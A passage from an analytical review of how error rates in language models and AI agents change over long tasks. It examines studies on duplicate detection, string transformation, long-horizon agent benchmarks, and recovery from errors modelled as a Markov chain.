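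On the first machine, the hazard of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The error rate for the codes and sums stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

Duplicate errors may have risen because the checks got harder, not because the model got worse at the same job. Repeats 150 or 300 steps apart could occur only late in a run, and the model missed 28 of 160 after step 200. For repeats 5 or 40 steps apart, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. It also wrongly flagged 39 new codes as repeats after step 200, compared with one before, but by then it had many more old codes to confuse them with. Late steps in real work can also be harder because they depend on more of what came before.

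Earlier mistakes probably don't explain the whole rise either. When Serval counted only steps with no previous error of any kind, the hazard still rose from about 0.1% to 1.3%, although the 1.3% figure is based on five errors.

The previously flawless counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The error rate for codes and sums hardly changed. An agent whose harness keeps adding search results or notes to the context might lose track of a simple value in the same way, although Serval tested only a few kinds of text.

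### Longer answers

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without tools. In separate tasks, the models had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, add long numbers, and multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted only if all of it was right, and most lengths had 100 problems.

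With a constant, independent risk at each position, success would fall exponentially with length. That curve fitted badly in all 19 combinations of model and task setting. Success stayed high on short problems and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344. Hou and colleagues describe the collapse with the formula

success = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

N is the number of positions, β₀ is the error rate at a length of one, and α is the factor by which the error rate per position grows with each position added. Risk is constant if α is 1, and the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. For example, if β₀ is 0.1% and α is 1.03, the model gets 95% of 25-letter strings right, 81% of 50-letter strings and 15% of 100-letter strings. If risk were constant and the model still got 95% of 25-letter strings right, it would get 82% of 100-letter strings right. Other curves that allow a sudden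 drop fitted about as well as this formula, so the results support a sudden drop but not this exact equation.

Hou and colleagues suggest that errors at one position affect the others. But mistakes that lead to more mistakes can't by themselves explain a fall in perfect answers, because a single mistake already makes an answer wrong. The risk of making that first mistake must be higher in longer answers. The study did not score individual positions, so we can't tell whether this risk rises along the string or is higher from the first letter. Longer strings also made the whole reply longer. Each prompt contained ten problems, so a model working on 100-letter strings had to write about 1,000 letters.

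*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested more recent models and found that all of them became less accurate as the strings they copied grew from about 130 to 4,000 binary digits. If only perfect copies count, though, accuracy would fall even if the risk of error per digit were constant, so the shape of the decline matters more than the fact that accuracy fell.

### Longer tasks for agents

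In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON by lengthening tasks in controlled ways. They either inserted necessary steps, such as a permission check before changing a file, or combined separate tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

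Success fell in all four settings as tasks got longer, slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came after only a small extension for web tasks, and after larger ones for operating-system and database tasks. If the risk were constant and every extension added the same amount of work, the largest drop would instead come first. For example, an agent that completes 80% of tasks with one part would complete 64% with two, 51% with three and 41% with four.

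The extensions added different amounts of work. A database extension could add two or three operations, and an operating-system extension one or two. Wang and colleagues describe the task sets as nested, with each level keeping the earlier tasks and adding longer ones. Any change in the score then comes from the added tasks, which could be harder for reasons other than length.

The combined tasks allow a cleaner test. If an agent completes both parts in one run less often than expected from its success rates on the separate parts, the shortfall measures how much combining them lowers its chance of success.

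Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared tasks of four lengths in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks, three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. The study defines four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reliability decay curve | pass^k at each task length |
| Variance amplification factor | Variance in success across long tasks, divided by the variance across short ones |
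| Graceful degradation score | Share of a task's subtasks completed, weighted by importance |
| Meltdown onset point | First step at which the agent's last five tool calls become unusually varied |

With the standard harness, single-run success averaged 76.3% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones.

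Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant risk per step would predict. They assume that tasks in the third length group have about four times as many steps as those in the first, the shortest. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of tasks in the first group, so a constant risk predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, in the third, but the model scored 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts, and the average of 50.5% is well above the predicted 34%. Differences between tasks can also slow the decline in success, so these results don't show that the risk per step falls.

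The factor of four is doubtful too. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The average graceful degradation score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

One result suggests that longer tasks are harder from the beginning. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this increase to errors that make further errors more likely. But a run that fails that early has had little time to accumulate errors, unless the first subtask is much longer in the longer tasks.

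The variance amplification factor was highest for the best models, but this mostly follows from their success rates. A success-or-failure outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones, which would give a variance ratio of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

The meltdown measure has a threshold of 1.711 bits of entropy, which an agent can exceed in five calls only by using at least four different tools. An agent would cross it by methodically listing files, reading one, editing it and running a test, but not by getting stuck repeating the same command. DeepSeek V3's "meltdowns" in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks may therefore mean only that it used a wider mix of tools.

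The harness can also change how quickly performance falls with length. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that runs as a 3D world. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through the Codex command-line tool.

### After an error

The 2024 study that introduced SWE-agent, an early coding agent, reported that 90.5% of the agent's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded. After one failed edit, the figure was 57.2%. The failure may have confused the agent, but difficult edits are also more likely to fail the first time.

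Suppose an agent has a 2% risk of error at every step on half of its tasks and a 20% risk on the other half, and errors never affect each other. Across all tasks, the risk is 18% right after an error and 10% right after a correct step. An analyst who ignored the differences between tasks would conclude that errors cause more errors.

An experimenter can avoid this by choosing at random which histories contain an error. Hard tasks are then as common among the histories with errors as among those without, so any later difference in accuracy comes from the inserted errors. The rewritten histories in the running-sum experiment follow this principle.

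Serval also inserted an error into the ledger task by adding ten to the counter in the model's previous answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps. Because the experimenter supplied the reminder, this shows that the model can use correct information it is given, but not that it can find its own mistakes.

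The scoring rule determines whether this counts as one error or many. The model made no new mistakes under the running-sum rule, because each counter was one more than the last, but every later line was wrong under the ledger's rule. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, counts such cases separately. Its most common long-run error was a turn that was correct in itself but relied on a wrong result from an earlier turn.

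Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, reduced the problem of task difficulty in another way, by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. His data cover 22 models and 108 tasks, with three runs of each model on each task. He defined a task's usual tools as those that appeared in more than half of its successful runs.

After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, but an agent that chooses an unusual tool for a good reason may need it several times in a row. Successful and failed runs did not differ measurably in their use of the usual tools until the second half of the run. Agents already in trouble may have started trying other tools, which would make the drift a symptom of failure as well as a possible cause.

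### Recovery against accumulation

Whether errors accumulate depends on how quickly agents repair them. The earlier model of clean, contaminated and failed runs is a Markov chain, so a run's next state depends only on its current one. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability e, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability f.

Only contaminated runs can fail, so the hazard is f multiplied by the share of surviving runs that contain an unrepaired error. With e at 3% and f at 5%, as before, the hazard develops like this:

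| Step | No recovery | 25% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 0.45% |
| 51 | 2.5% | 0.46% |
| 101 | 2.8% | 0.46% |

If agents can't recover from errors, contaminated runs make up a growing share of the surviving runs, and the hazard is still rising after 100 steps. When agents can recover, they soon repair errors about as fast as they make new ones, and the hazard settles near e × f/(r + f), the error rate multiplied by the chance that an error proves fatal. In this example, the formula gives 0.5%, slightly above the exact value.

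Errors that quickly become fatal flatten the hazard too. If the agent never recovers but f is 50%, the hazard reaches about 3% within ten steps and stays there. A flat hazard therefore means that errors don't last long, either because the agent repairs them or because they soon cause the task to fail.

The chain also assumes that a run that has recovered behaves like one that never made a mistake. Self-conditioning would make this false if the old mistakes stay in the context. Suppose a run that has recovered once is twice as likely to make another error, so its e is 6%. Even with the 25% chance of recovery, the hazard then rises from about 0.5% at step 11 towards 0.85%, because fewer of the surviving runs have never made an error. Removing old mistakes from the context could prevent this rise. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy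 on the running sum, although this works only if the task doesn't depend on older information.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a way to test the assumption that an agent's next state depends only on its present one. It fits Markov chains to logs of agent runs, with states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying. One test checks whether the previous state also helps to predict the next, and another checks whether the chain predicts when runs succeed. On 15 simulated datasets in which earlier states did matter, the first test rejected the simple chain every time and the second never did. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still be wrong about what happens after an error.

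The study validated its method only on simulated runs, so it doesn't show that real agents behave like a Markov chain. To find out, researchers would need to label the steps of real runs consistently, including the steps where an agent makes an error and repairs it.
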